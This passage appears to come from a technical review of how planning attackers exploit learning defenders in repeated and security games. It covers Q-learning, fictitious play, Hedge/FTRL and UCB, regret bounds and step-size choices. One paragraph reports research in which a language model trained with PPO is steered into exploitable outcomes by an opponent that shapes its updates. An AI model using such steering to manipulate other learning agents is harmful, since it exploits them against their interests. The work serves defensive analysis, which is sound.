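Arslantas and colleagues point out that the construction is not specific to security or to Q-learning. It requires finitely many actions, a bounded learner state, and a known rule for how that state changes. For some learners, the planning problem is much easier than for a Q-learner.

One of these is fictitious play, in which the learner best responds to the observed frequencies of the other player's past actions. The attacker only has to track those frequencies and the number of rounds. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows how an attacker can keep such a learner playing a chosen action. For each learner action, the attacker solves a linear program to find the mix of its own actions that earns it the most, subject to that learner action being a best response. It then picks the solution that earns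 it the most overall and plays a sequence of actions with the frequencies in that mix.

In their example, the attacker chooses between U and D, and the learner between L, B and R. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff and then the learner's.

| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| D | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If both sides use fictitious play, they settle on U and L, and the attacker earns 6 per round. If the attacker always plays D, the learner moves to R and the attacker earns 7. But the learner prefers B as long as the frequency of U is between 1/6 and 7/10. By repeating the sequence U, D, D, D, D, D, the attacker keeps the frequency in this range from the second round on and earns an average of about 14.17. Vundurthy and colleagues describe this as more than the Stackelberg payoff, but they assume a Stackelberg attacker commits to a single action. If the attacker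 can commit to a mixed strategy, this average equals the Stackelberg value.

Experience-weighted attraction, a model of how people learn in games, keeps a score for each action. The score depends on the payoffs the player received and, with an adjustable weight, on the payoffs other actions would have given. A weight of zero gives a form of reinforcement learning, and full weight gives something close to fictitious play. The attacker can track these scores just as it tracks Q-values.

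If the attacker doesn't know the learner's parameters, it can run one tracker for each plausible setting and see which predicts best. Suppose that in the two-server example it considers step sizes of 0.5 and 0.1 equally likely, and the defender successfully guards A in round 1. The chance of guarding A again is 73% under the larger step size and 55% under the smaller. If the defender guards A again, the attacker's confidence in the larger step size rises from 50% to only 57%, so it needs many such observations to tell the two apart.

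*The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) describes the state of a two-action Hedge (multiplicative weights) learner by a single number s, the gap between the two actions' total payoffs. Each attack moves s by a fixed amount. The order of attacks doesn't affect the final s, so many sequences lead to the same state. A game of 700 rounds has 2^700 possible attack sequences but only 245,350 combinations of round and state, which a computer can easily work backwards through. The resulting plan depends on the number of rounds left, so it isn't stationary.

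Planning also clearly beats greed here. In Guo and Mu's example, the attacker chooses between L and R. L earns 1 if the learner plays U and −1 if it plays D, while R earns 0 against U and 3 against D. The game value is 0.6. L lowers s by 2, R raises it by 3, and the learner starts at s = 0 with an even mix of U and D. A greedy attacker begins with R, which earns 1.5 immediately, and keeps playing it until the learner plays U about 80% of the time. The game then repeats a five-round cycle in which the attacker averages 0.642 per round. The attacker plays L and R in exactly the equilibrium proportions over each cycle, so its gain over the game value comes entirely from when it plays each action.

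Guo and Mu prove that the best plan also repeats every five rounds, except for a short stretch at the end, but with a different sequence of attacks. The attacker can improve on the greedy cycle by playing L, R, L, R, L from the start, which takes s through 0, −2, 1, −1 and 2 and back to 0. The attacker then averages 0.667. It earns nothing in the first round, when R would have earned 1.5, but it keeps the learner close to an even mix, where each update shifts the learner's probabilities the most.

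*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis) treats the continuous-time version of Hedge with any number of actions. The state consists of the cumulative payoffs and the time left, and a differential equation replaces the Bellman equation. The paper solves this equation exactly for zero-sum games, where an optimal attacker plays the same mixed strategy throughout. In general-sum games, by contrast, planning against a widely used no-regret learner is intractable in the worst case, as Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*.

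### Which learner states an attacker can reach

An attacker may want to know whether it can make the defender behave in a particular way, such as leaving the database unguarded on a certain day. Legal moves can push a Q-learner's estimates only so far, which in the example with servers A and B keeps the probability of guarding A between 12% and 88%. An FTRL learner's totals have no such limits, but the game's payoffs may still prevent the attacker from moving them in some directions.

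Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, determine exactly when an attacker can steer a single FTRL learner from any mixed strategy to any other, using only its own legal moves. They work in continuous time and consider only strategies that give every learner action some probability. Steering is possible if and only if the game meets two conditions:

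- The attacker has a mixed strategy that uses all of its actions and makes the learner indifferent among all of the learner's actions.
- By varying its mix, the attacker can change the learner's relative payoffs in every direction. Formally, if the learner has n actions, its payoff matrix must have rank n − 1 after subtracting each column's average.

The first condition gives the attacker a neutral position from which a small change in the mix can push the learner either way. If the condition fails, some combination of the learner's totals can move in only one direction.

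Rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions, since the attacker can make the learner indifferent by playing each action a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues then change one payoff, so that the learner earns 3 instead of 0 when both sides play scissors. Now the only attacker strategy that makes the learner indifferent is rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which leaves out paper. This causes a problem for the attacker, which shows up in the gap between the learner's total for rock and the average of its totals for paper and scissors. The gap doesn't change when the attacker plays rock or scissors, but each time the attacker plays paper, rock falls behind by another 1.5, and the attacker can never reverse this.

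The game introduced at the start, with a database worth 3 units and a web server worth 1, meets both conditions. The defender is indifferent when the attacker hits the database a quarter of the time, and attacks on the two targets push the defender in different directions. The attacker can therefore make a multiplicative-weights defender's probability of guarding the database arbitrarily small. With η = 0.1, moving the defender from an even split to guarding the database only 5% of the time takes 30 days of attacks on the web server. The theorem doesn't show whether the attacker would gain overall, because it doesn't account for how long steering takes or what the attacker earns along the way.

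Together, the two conditions also imply that the attacker needs at least as many actions as the learner. If the defender has more actions than the attacker, there are some mixed strategies the attacker can't steer it to, but the others may still be harmful.

This count no longer applies when there are several learners. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which an attacker with three actions steers three learners at once, each with two actions. The attacker can vary its mix of actions in only two independent directions, yet it controls three probabilities. This works because the third learner's payoffs depend on what the other two are doing, so pushing the first learner and then the second leaves the third in a different place than pushing them in the opposite order. A driver parks in a similar way, combining turns with forward and backward motion to move the car sideways. For games with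 several learners, Zhang and colleagues prove only sufficient conditions for steering, so an attacker may succeed even where these conditions fail.

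## What planned attacks achieved against simulated Q-learners

Arslantas and colleagues tested their planned attacks in simulations of small repeated games (2024) and a network of three servers (2025). In the repeated games, the learner had a step size of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.01, the attacker's discount factor was 0.8, and each result is an average over 100 trials. They also ran every game with a second Q-learner in the attacker's place, so the reported gains compare an attacker that plans with full knowledge to one that learns by trial and error.

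A temperature of 0.01 leaves very little exploration. If a learner's estimates for its two actions are both 0 and it then receives a single payoff of 1 for one of them, it will repeat that action with a probability of 99.3%. An attacker with a copy of the estimates can nearly always predict such a learner's next action.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two Q-learners cooperated 95% of the time. When a planner replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the planner defected while getting the learner to cooperate. The planner's utility rose from 0.1041 to 0.2051.

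A learner can keep cooperating with an attacker who exploits it if it has learned a low value for defecting. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the learner has mostly defected when the attacker was also defecting, its estimate for defecting is about 1, and it will keep cooperating as long as cooperating yields more than 1 on average.

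An attacker that cooperates in 40% of rounds, evenly spaced, earns an average of 4.2 while the learner earns 1.2. The learner would earn 2.6 by defecting, but it doesn't learn this because a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it takes. A player who understood the game would defect every time and hold the attacker to 1, the Stackelberg value of this game.

The published utilities are harder to interpret than the cooperation rates. Arslantas and colleagues define utility as the discounted total from the first round, scaled to a per-round figure. At a discount factor of 0.8, the first 20 rounds carry 98.8% of the weight. The doubling therefore describes the opening of the game, unlike the fall in cooperation, which describes the whole run. The paper also doesn't give the payoff matrix, so readers can't tell how close 0.2051 is to the most an attacker could get.

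### A zero-sum game and three-player games

The result closest to a security problem comes from a randomly generated zero-sum game with four actions per player, in which the learner loses whatever the planner gains. The planner got a utility of 0.5340, about 20% more than the Q-learning attacker's 0.4465. But the paper doesn't give the game value, so we can't tell how much of the 0.5340 any competent attacker could have secured and how much came from exploiting the learner.

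The three-player experiments tested what happens when the planner's aims differ from the learners' to varying degrees.

| Game | Player | All three use Q-learning | One planner | Two planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aims | Every player | 0.1593 | 0.2396 | |
| Opposed aims | Attacker | −0.1470 | −0.0810 | |
| Opposed aims | Each learner | 0.1470 | 0.0810 | |
| Two rivals and a third player | First rival | 0.3640 | 0.4995 | 0.5092 |
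| Two rivals and a third player | Second rival | −0.3640 | −0.4995 | −0.5092 |
| Two rivals and a third player | Third player | 0.4280 | 0.4875 | 0.4854 |

When all three players had the same goal, the planner raised everyone's payoff by 50%. Steering a learner can therefore help it, by moving it out of a habit that was bad for the whole group. When the planner's goal was the opposite of the learners', it cut its own loss and each learner's gain by 45%.

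In the last game, two rivals have exactly opposite payoffs and a third player has unrelated ones. The third player is always a Q-learner, and it does better when one or both rivals plan. Arslantas and colleagues say this is because its payoffs happen to align with the winning rival's.

When the second rival switched from Q-learning to planning, its loss grew from 0.4995 to 0.5092. These figures can't both come from exact planning. The strategy that secures 0.5092 against a planner was also available to the first rival against a Q-learner, so its best plan there should have earned at least as much. The likely cause of the discrepancy is the grid, which was coarser when the planner had to track two learners instead of one. Random variation between trials may also have contributed, and the tables have no error bars. If the grid is the cause, the coarser plan earned at least 2% less than the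 best one, so these experiments probably understate what an exact planner would gain.

### A network of three servers

The 2025 study moved the attack to a stochastic game. Its model is similar to one that Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar developed for intrusion detection in *Stochastic games for security in networks with interdependent nodes* (2009). In this model, a server's effective value includes part of the value of the servers that rely on it. Servers also support each other's security, and an attack is more likely to succeed against a server with less support.

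In each round, the attacker picks a server to attack and the defender picks one to guard. Either can also do nothing, so each has four actions. An attack on an unguarded server succeeds with a probability between 40% (full support) and 70% (no support), and an attack on a guarded one between 20% and 50%. The attacker's reward is the probability of success times the server's effective value. The published parameters give the following results for attacks on an intact network.

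| Server | Effective value | Chance of success, unguarded | Chance of success, guarded | Reward, unguarded | Reward, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 40% | 20% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 46% | 26% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 22 | 43% | 23% | 9.5 | 5.1 |

On the natural reading of the model, a compromised server stops supporting its neighbours, which makes them easier to break into. Compromising server 3 then raises the chance of breaking into an unguarded server 2 from 46% to 55%, the largest effect any one server has on another here. Attacking servers 1 and 2 first doesn't make server 3 easier to break into, because they give it no support.

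The table also shows that server 3 is the best immediate target even when the defender is guarding it, so a greedy attacker will always attack it first, whatever it knows about the defender's Q-values. The best immediate target depends on where the defender is only after the attacker has taken server 3. A network with more evenly matched targets would probably give a planner more chances to exploit the learner.

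After a failed attack, or a round in which the attacker does nothing, there is a 20% chance that the network returns to its intact state and a 30% chance that the game ends. Most episodes therefore last only a few rounds. The defender was a Q-learner with a step size of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.5, 1 or 2. Arslantas and colleagues ran 50 trials of 2,000 episodes for each setting and averaged the attacker's discounted reward per episode.

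The simulations compared four attackers: a planner with the larger neural network, a planner with the smaller one, a greedy attacker that, like the planners, knew the game and the defender's Q-values, and an ordinary Q-learning attacker.

The larger planner earned the most, followed by the smaller planner and then the greedy attacker. Planning also beat ordinary Q-learning. The comparison with the greedy attacker is the most informative because the planner and the greedy attacker have the same information and differ only in whether they look ahead. Some of the planner's advantage therefore comes from looking ahead, not just from knowing what the defender is likely to do next.

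The size of that advantage is unclear because the paper reports rewards only as plots. The paper also doesn't specify whether the attacker plans beyond the current episode. If it doesn't, it ignores most of the lasting effect of its moves on the Q-values, and an attacker that planned across episodes could do better.

Arslantas and colleagues put more emphasis on the finding that the attacker consistently earned more than the defender. This provides little evidence about learning, because the attacker's reward in this model is a probability times a positive value and can never be negative. If the defender loses what the attacker gains, even an attacker who chose targets at random would earn more than the defender.

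The defender was also about as simple as a reinforcement learner can be. It used a table of 36 Q-values and never changed its step size or temperature in response to events. The study tested no defender designed to resist manipulation, so its results can't show how much of the attack a modest precaution would have stopped.

### Why more exploration helped every attacker

As the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2, the planner's reward went up, but its lead over the Q-learning attacker shrank. Arslantas and colleagues describe the smaller lead as reduced vulnerability, even though the planner attacked the defender more successfully at the higher temperature.

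The game with a database worth 3 units and a web server worth 1 shows how both can happen. At a temperature close to zero, the learner always guards the server with the higher estimate. An attacker with a copy of the estimates knows which server that is and attacks the other one. Each break-in at the database lowers the estimate for guarding the web server. Once that estimate drops below −1, the learner guards the database from then on, because its estimate for guarding the database can never fall below −1.

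From then on the attacker takes 1 unit a day from the web server. No plan can earn more in the long run, because the learner's average loss from an action matches its estimate for that action, and the learner never chooses an action with an estimate below −1. An attacker who can't predict the learner is guaranteed only the game value of 0.75, so knowing the estimates is worth up to 0.25 units a day.

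At a very high temperature, the learner guards each server half the time, regardless of its estimates. An attacker who hits the database every day gains 1.5 units on average. But this requires no knowledge of the estimates, and an ordinary learning attacker would soon discover that the database yields more. As the temperature goes from very low to very high, the informed attacker's average gain rises from 1 to 1.5, while the value of its information falls to zero.

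The network results fit this pattern. Suppose the defender loses what the attacker gains, and it estimates that guarding server 3 on an intact network is worth 4.4 units more than any other action, which is the immediate difference it makes. The defender then guards server 3 in 96% of rounds at a temperature of 1 but only 75% at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature raises the average reward of an attacker who attacks server 3 without any planning from 5.2 to 6.2.

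At a higher temperature, each update gives the attacker less control over what the learner does. If two actions have equal estimates and an attack raises one by 0.5, the learner's probability of choosing that action rises from 50% to 73% at a temperature of 0.5, but only to 56% at a temperature of 2.

A defender should therefore judge a temperature setting by its total expected loss rather than by how much better a planner does than an ordinary attacker. Extra randomness adds little loss when the best defence is close to an even mix, as in matching pennies. In this network, one server is worth twice as much as the next, so random guarding leads to large losses.

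### Later simulations with other learners

Both sets of experiments come from one research group at Bilkent University in Ankara. Arslantaş's 2024 master's thesis, *Heterogeneity and strategic sophistication in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, had already applied the approach to stochastic security games. No one seems to have independently replicated either study, and Arslantaş's publication page listed no follow-up as of mid-2026. But other researchers have run related simulations, some with much larger learners.

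Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, attacked learners that use upper confidence bounds (UCB). A UCB learner keeps an average payoff for each action, adds a bonus that is larger for actions it has rarely tried, and takes the action with the highest sum. The attacker gives one action high payoffs until the learner prefers it. The attacker then switches to a strategy that exploits the learner for as long as the learner keeps choosing that action.

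In random games with ten actions a side, the attacker earned an average of 2,107 over 20,000 rounds with this plan, compared with 9,897 from playing its Stackelberg strategy throughout. The learner abandoned the chosen action two rounds after the switch, but the attacker kept playing a strategy that no longer worked. In simulated security games, the attacker earned 3,058 with the plan and 3,048 with the Stackelberg strategy, a gain of 0.3%.

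The plan gained much more in a small game built to suit it. If the attacker went back to its Stackelberg strategy once the trap stopped working, it earned 150,188 over 200,000 rounds, compared with 95,009 when it played that strategy from the start. When Kocabay and colleagues gave the learner a rule for resetting itself after a sudden drop in payoffs, the trap lasted only three rounds and the attacker ended up slightly worse off than without the trap.

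The size of this gain is misleading, though, because the baseline is weak. The attacker's Stackelberg strategy in this game leaves the learner indifferent between its two actions, and the simulated learner split its choices about evenly instead of breaking the tie in the attacker's favour. If it had broken the tie that way, the attacker would have earned about 181,800, more than it got from the deception.

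The attacker could also have avoided the tie by playing its profitable action 89% of the time, instead of the 90.9% in the Stackelberg strategy. The learner would then slightly prefer the right action, and by the UCB formula the attacker would earn about 177,000 without deceiving the learner. Most of the reported gain came from how the learner's earlier experience broke the tie, and very little came from the 3,526 rounds in which the trap held.

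Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, provide a cleaner test of whether an attacker is steering a learner. They trained an attacker to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against several kinds of opponent. One was a simple learner that adjusts how likely it is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round. Both players started by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the attacker in only 16.4%.

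Lee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the attacker using its final policy in every match, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The final policy alone could not have produced the earlier cooperation, so the way the attacker changed its behaviour during the original experiment must have mattered. The network study's comparison with a greedy attacker doesn't isolate this effect, because both the greedy attacker and the planner keep responding to the learner's current estimates.

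The same method failed to steer the learner in a larger game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. The learner in this game is a neural network trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The attacker earned more than the learner but ended up updating much as an ordinary learner would. Lee and colleagues suspect that the restricted form of their update rule caused this, so the result is weak evidence that larger learners are safe.

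Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, steered a much larger learner, a language model with about two billion parameters that they trained with PPO as it played. When two such models both learned normally, they ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. When one model was instead trained to influence the other's updates, it led the other into outcomes it could exploit, both in that game and in matching pennies and chicken. Each player still had only two actions, so the task was not much harder even though the learner was larger.

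Exact planning remains practical only for small games. The method in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) computes the best attack on any learner that responds only to how often the attacker has played each action. It fills in a table whose size grows as the number of rounds raised to the number of attacker actions. With the network study's four actions and a game of 1,000 rounds, the table would have on the order of a trillion entries.

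## Estimating the gain when the attacker's gain is the defender's loss

In a zero-sum game, a defender can limit its expected losses in advance without simulating attacks. It needs a learning rule with a known bound on regret, because the same bound limits what an attacker can gain from knowing the rule.

### How regret caps the damage

Over T rounds of a game with value V, an attacker who plays well can expect

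T × V ≤ attacker's total payoff ≤ T × V + learner's regret.

The lower limit holds because the attacker can secure V in every round with a max-min strategy, the mixed strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. For the upper limit, let x̄ be the average of the attacker's mixed strategies over the T rounds. A learner that had stuck to a single action b would have lost T × u(x̄, b). Regret is the learner's actual loss minus the smallest of these losses, and in a zero-sum game the actual loss equals the attacker's payoff. Therefore

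attacker's total payoff = T × (min over b of u(x̄, b)) + learner's regret.

No mixed strategy guarantees the attacker more than V, so the minimum is at most V. This proves the upper limit.

The attacker's surplus is whatever it earns above T × V. Rearranging the equation, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis do, gives its exact size:

surplus = learner's regret − T × (V − min over b of u(x̄, b)).

If the attacker's average mix guarantees 0.01 less than V, the attacker gives up 100 units over 10,000 rounds. To profit, it has to stay close to max-min proportions on average and gain from the timing of its actions.

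Against a no-regret defender, the attacker's average payoff per round therefore approaches V in the long run. Over a short horizon, the cap on the attacker's payoff can be loose. In the game with a database worth 3 units and a web server worth 1, V is 0.75, and the standard bound for multiplicative weights allows a regret of about 50 units over 100 days, so the attacker might take 125 units instead of 75. Over 10,000 days, the cap is about 8,000 units, which is 7% more than 7,500.

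The cap is of little use for a Q-learner with a fixed temperature, because its regret can grow in proportion to T. The cap also fails in general-sum games, because the attacker's gain is no longer the learner's loss.

### Where the surplus comes from

The cap leaves open how much of the regret an attacker can actually collect. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis answer this for FTRL learners with a constant step size, using a potential function. For multiplicative weights, the function is

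Φ(S) = (1/η) ln Σ exp(η S(b)),

where S(b) is, as before, the running total for action b. Φ is a smoothed maximum: it exceeds the largest total by at most (ln m)/η, where m is the number of learner actions. If S(b) rises slightly, Φ rises by that amount times the learner's current probability of playing b.

Suppose first that the learner updates continuously. As the attacker plays, each total S(b) falls at the rate action b would lose, so Φ falls at exactly the rate the learner loses. The attacker's total payoff is therefore Φ at the start minus Φ at the end, regardless of the order of the attacks.

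At the start all totals are 0, so Φ is (ln m)/η. At the end Φ is at least the largest total, which is at least −T × V. The surplus in continuous time is therefore at most (ln m)/η.

A real learner updates only once per round and plays an outdated mix in between. Φ is convex, so during a round it falls by less than its slope at the start of the round would predict. The attacker earns the full predicted amount and keeps the difference. Assos and colleagues show that this bonus is at most η/2 per round if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, which gives

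surplus ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/2.

Reducing the step size makes the first term larger and the second smaller. In the alternating attack on matching pennies, Φ returns to its starting value every two rounds, so the attacker's whole gain comes from outdated mixes.

### Passive surplus

Suppose a defender decides in each round whether to switch on a filter. An attack earns 1 if the filter is off and 0 if it is on, so the game value is 0. A multiplicative-weights learner starts at 50/50, and after t attacks it leaves the filter off with probability 1/(1 + e^(ηt)). These probabilities add up to about (ln 2)/η, which is the attacker's expected total gain from repeating the same attack while the learner shifts to keeping the filter on.

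More generally, the attacker can repeat a max-min strategy. The learner then loses V per round if it plays a best response to that strategy, and more if it plays any other action. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that the surplus from this plan is of order N/η, where N is the number of learner actions that are not best responses. The theorem assumes full feedback and a regularizer that sums the same function of each action's probability. Its constants depend on how unequal the extra losses are. If N is 0, the plan yields no surplus.

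The loss can grow more slowly than the number of bad actions. For multiplicative weights, Assos and colleagues' formula gives a long-run surplus of ln(m/k)/η when k of the m actions are best responses. With one good action, going from one bad action to 100 raises the surplus from 0.69/η to 4.6/η. The surplus does not depend on how much worse the bad actions are, because the learner takes longer to abandon an action that is only slightly worse.

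A slow learner can also lose more than the game value when it has no bad actions. In the game with the database and the web server, both of the defender's actions are best responses to the attacker's max-min strategy. Multiplicative weights starts with an even split, while the safe mix guards the database 75% of the time. At η = 0.01, an attacker can hit the database every day for 37 days, until the learner reaches 75%, and gain a total of about 13 units above the game value. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call this gain selection surplus, and it also grows as 1/η.

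### Active surplus

Alternating between heads and tails works in matching pennies because the learner always reacts one round late. Assos and colleagues extended the attack to other zero-sum games in which the attacker has a max-min strategy to which the learner has two best responses, and those responses give different payoffs against at least one action the strategy uses.

The attacker then alternates between two mixes that average to its max-min strategy, one with more of that action and one with less. In rock-paper-scissors, it can play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9 in one round and 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 in the next. After the round with extra rock, the learner shifts towards paper. In the next round the attacker plays less rock and more scissors, so paper loses more often than it wins.

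The gain from each pair of rounds is roughly η times a weighted variance of the payoffs across the learner's actions. The attacker therefore gains most when the learner keeps substantial probability on actions with very different payoffs. Over T rounds, the surplus is of order ηT.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this result to other FTRL learners and estimated how often the condition holds. If the payoffs are independent random numbers between −1 and 1, it holds whenever the game has no pure equilibrium, which is a pair of single actions that neither player would gain by changing. A pure equilibrium exists in two thirds of random games with two actions per player, 30% of those with three, and 4% of those with five. The filter game has a pure equilibrium, so alternation gains nothing extra in the long run.

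Their theorem also requires a small step size, below 1/m for multiplicative weights. With 30 actions per player, the surplus it guarantees is less than ηT divided by 10^18. An assessor can use the theorem for the surplus's growth rate, but needs simulations to estimate its size.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis ran simulations with full feedback on three games: rock-paper-scissors, a game in which two of the learner's four actions are bad, and a random game with 30 actions per player. They tested three regularizers and five step sizes, from η = 1 down to η = 1/T. In rock-paper-scissors, repeating the max-min strategy earned exactly zero, while alternation earned a surplus against all three regularizers. In the other two games, repeating the max-min strategy earned a surplus, which was larger at smaller step sizes, and alternation added to it. The surplus in the random game was far above the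 theorem's guarantee.

### Choosing the step size

The table shows what an attacker can gain from a multiplicative-weights learner over 10,000 rounds. The filter column uses (ln 2)/η, and the matching-pennies column uses T × tanh(η)/2, which is close to ηT/2.

| Step size η | Filter game (passive) | Matching pennies (active) | Database and web server (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 498 | 375 |
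| 0.01 | 69 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 5 | 135 |

The columns come from different games, so the numbers in a row don't add up to any one defender's loss. The last column combines both sources in a single game. The attacker repeats a four-day cycle, with one attack on the database and three on the web server, which keeps the learner near an even split. At the end, it attacks the database every day until the learner guards it 75% of the time. A better plan may exist, so these figures are lower bounds on the attacker's best result.

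Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.001 almost eliminates the gain from alternation, but the defender then takes a hundred times as long to abandon a bad action. For a learner with two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the upper bound (ln 2)/η + ηT/2 is lowest at η = √(2 ln 2/T). At T = 10,000, this η is about 0.012 and the bound is 118 units. A step size near 1/√T, here 0.01, is therefore a sensible default for a defender that doesn't know which kind of game it is in.

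A defender that knows more can choose a better step size. If one action is clearly best whatever the attacker does, a large step size finds it quickly and gives the attacker little to exploit. If the defender already starts close to its safe mix, a small step size keeps it there. The right step size also depends on the units of the payoffs, since η multiplies them. A company that switches from counting thousands of dollars to counting dollars has to divide η by 1,000.

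At η = 0.01, the surplus in the last column is less than 1% of the 7,500 units the attacker can secure anyway. With a fixed even split between the servers, the defender could lose up to 7,500 units more than the game value.

### Steep and non-steep regularizers

A regularizer is steep if the slope of its penalty becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. Multiplicative weights has a steep regularizer, so it never gives an action zero probability. The squared penalty, also called the Euclidean regularizer, is not steep.

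In the filter game with η = 0.01, a squared-penalty learner no longer leaves the filter off after the first 100 rounds. Multiplicative weights takes about 460 rounds to reduce the probability of leaving it off to 1%, and about 920 to reduce it to 0.01%. The passive surplus is 1/(4η), or 25 units, against the squared-penalty learner and 69 units against multiplicative weights.

The ranking reverses when the attacker alternates between actions. In matching pennies, one round of heads moves a squared-penalty learner about twice as far from 50/50 as a multiplicative-weights learner, so over 10,000 rounds it loses 100 units instead of 50. In rock-paper-scissors, it loses about three times as much as multiplicative weights. Simulations at equal step sizes showed the same pattern. The squared-penalty learner lost less to a fixed attacker and more to an alternating one, and the gap against the alternating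 attacker was especially large in the 30-action game.

Comparing regularizers at the same step size η is somewhat unfair, because each has its own best η. When η is tuned to minimize each regularizer's upper bound on surplus, the bounds for a two-action learner over 10,000 rounds are 100 units with the squared penalty and 118 with multiplicative weights. With 30 actions, they are about 540 and 260. The choice of regularizer therefore matters little in small games, but multiplicative weights has the better guarantee in large ones.

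Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis emphasize a different quantity, which they call the price of best response: the surplus a learner must give up to get within a distance ε of its best response. It stays bounded for the squared penalty but grows as ln(1/ε) for multiplicative weights, because a learner that takes longer to converge gives the attacker more time to alternate. This favours the squared penalty when even rare use of a bad action is dangerous.

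Under bandit feedback, a learner that drops an action completely gets no more information about it, so it won't detect if the action becomes useful again. To avoid this, the learner has to explore deliberately by sometimes playing actions it estimates to be bad.

### Shrinking steps and noisy feedback

A defender that doesn't know how long it will operate can shrink its step size over time instead of setting η to 1/√T, which requires knowing T. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis studied step sizes proportional to t^(−ρ) in round t, with ρ between 0 and 1. With these step sizes, the surplus from any fixed attacker strategy stays below a constant under either multiplicative weights or the squared penalty, because the large early steps let the defender drop bad actions before losing much.

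Attackers who vary their play can still gain more over time. Alternation earns on the order of T^(1−ρ), and exploiting the mix the learner settles into earns on the order of T^ρ if that mix is not safe. Both rates are √T at ρ = 1/2. With a step size of 1/√t, a multiplicative-weights learner loses about 100 units over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. That is twice its loss with a constant step size of 0.01, but the defender doesn't have to know T in advance.

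The same paper examines whether noise in the learner's payoff totals would protect the learner from an attacker that never sees the noise and fixes its whole plan in advance. If the errors are fresh each round and don't carry over, the growth rates stay the same. Errors that accumulate in the totals can help the learner when the step size shrinks slowly, with ρ below 1/2. The noise then pushes the learner towards one action at a time, and a single attack hardly changes its behaviour. In matching pennies, this reduces the attacker's best possible surplus from order T^(1−ρ) to order √T, so the noise only offsets the harm from using larger steps.

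The evidence for active surplus is much weaker under bandit feedback. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis ran 500 trials of 5,000 rounds for each setting. The passive surplus was still clear in the games with bad actions, but in rock-paper-scissors the median gain from alternation was close to zero at every step size.

At small step sizes, this test could hardly have detected the effect. With multiplicative weights and η = 0.014, the full-feedback calculation predicts a gain of less than 3 units, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 58 units in either direction. At η = 1, the calculation predicts a gain of about 180 units, which the test should have detected. So bandit noise probably weakens the attack at large step sizes, much as accumulating errors do in the later paper.

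Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider two explanations. Noise may hide a surplus that persists on average, or it may cancel the surplus. They lean slightly towards the first. A defender with bandit feedback shouldn't assume it is safe from alternation until someone establishes which explanation is right.

### Learners that lose less

The √T scale comes from these learning rules, and a defender with enough information can do better. If it knows the game, it can play its safe mix in every round and give up no surplus. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows how to combine this safety with learning in symmetric zero-sum games, where V is 0. The learner starts from a known safe strategy that uses every action often enough. It risks only a constant total loss, however long the game lasts, and can still win amounts proportional to T from a weak opponent.

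A defender that doesn't know the payoffs can estimate them as it plays. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rule that limits any adaptive attacker's expected surplus to a constant times (ln T)². The learner plays near an estimated safe mix and adjusts it after each attack, so that the losses of an attacker who favours some actions offset the learner's losses from estimation errors. When T grows from 10,000 to a million, (ln T)² slightly more than doubles, while √T grows tenfold.

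The constant depends on the game and can be large. For games with two actions per player and a unique equilibrium, *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) gives a bound with terms (ln T)/Δ³ and (ln T)²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest payoff difference within any row or column. With Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, these terms add up to about 17,700 before multiplying by the bound's unspecified constants. The tuned multiplicative-weights bound is much smaller at that horizon, at 118, but it assumes full feedback.

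Zhang's rule also requires the defender to observe the attacker's action in every round. Zhang notes that without this information, no learner can guarantee a surplus that grows more slowly than √T, even in games with two actions per player. A network defender often learns about an intrusion only from the damage, and may be unable to tell which action caused it.

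## Estimating the gain when interests only partly conflict

Most security problems are general-sum, because each side has costs that bring the other no benefit. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), an attacker on a mobile network chooses how much effort to put into an attack. If the cost of effort grows with its square, the attacker's net gain from the most profitable attack is half of the damage it causes, because the cost of effort offsets the other half. The defender bears the damage and also pays to harden the network. Strict access controls slow intruders but also hinder legitimate users, and *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) includes this hindrance in the defender's problem. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time without benefiting the attacker.

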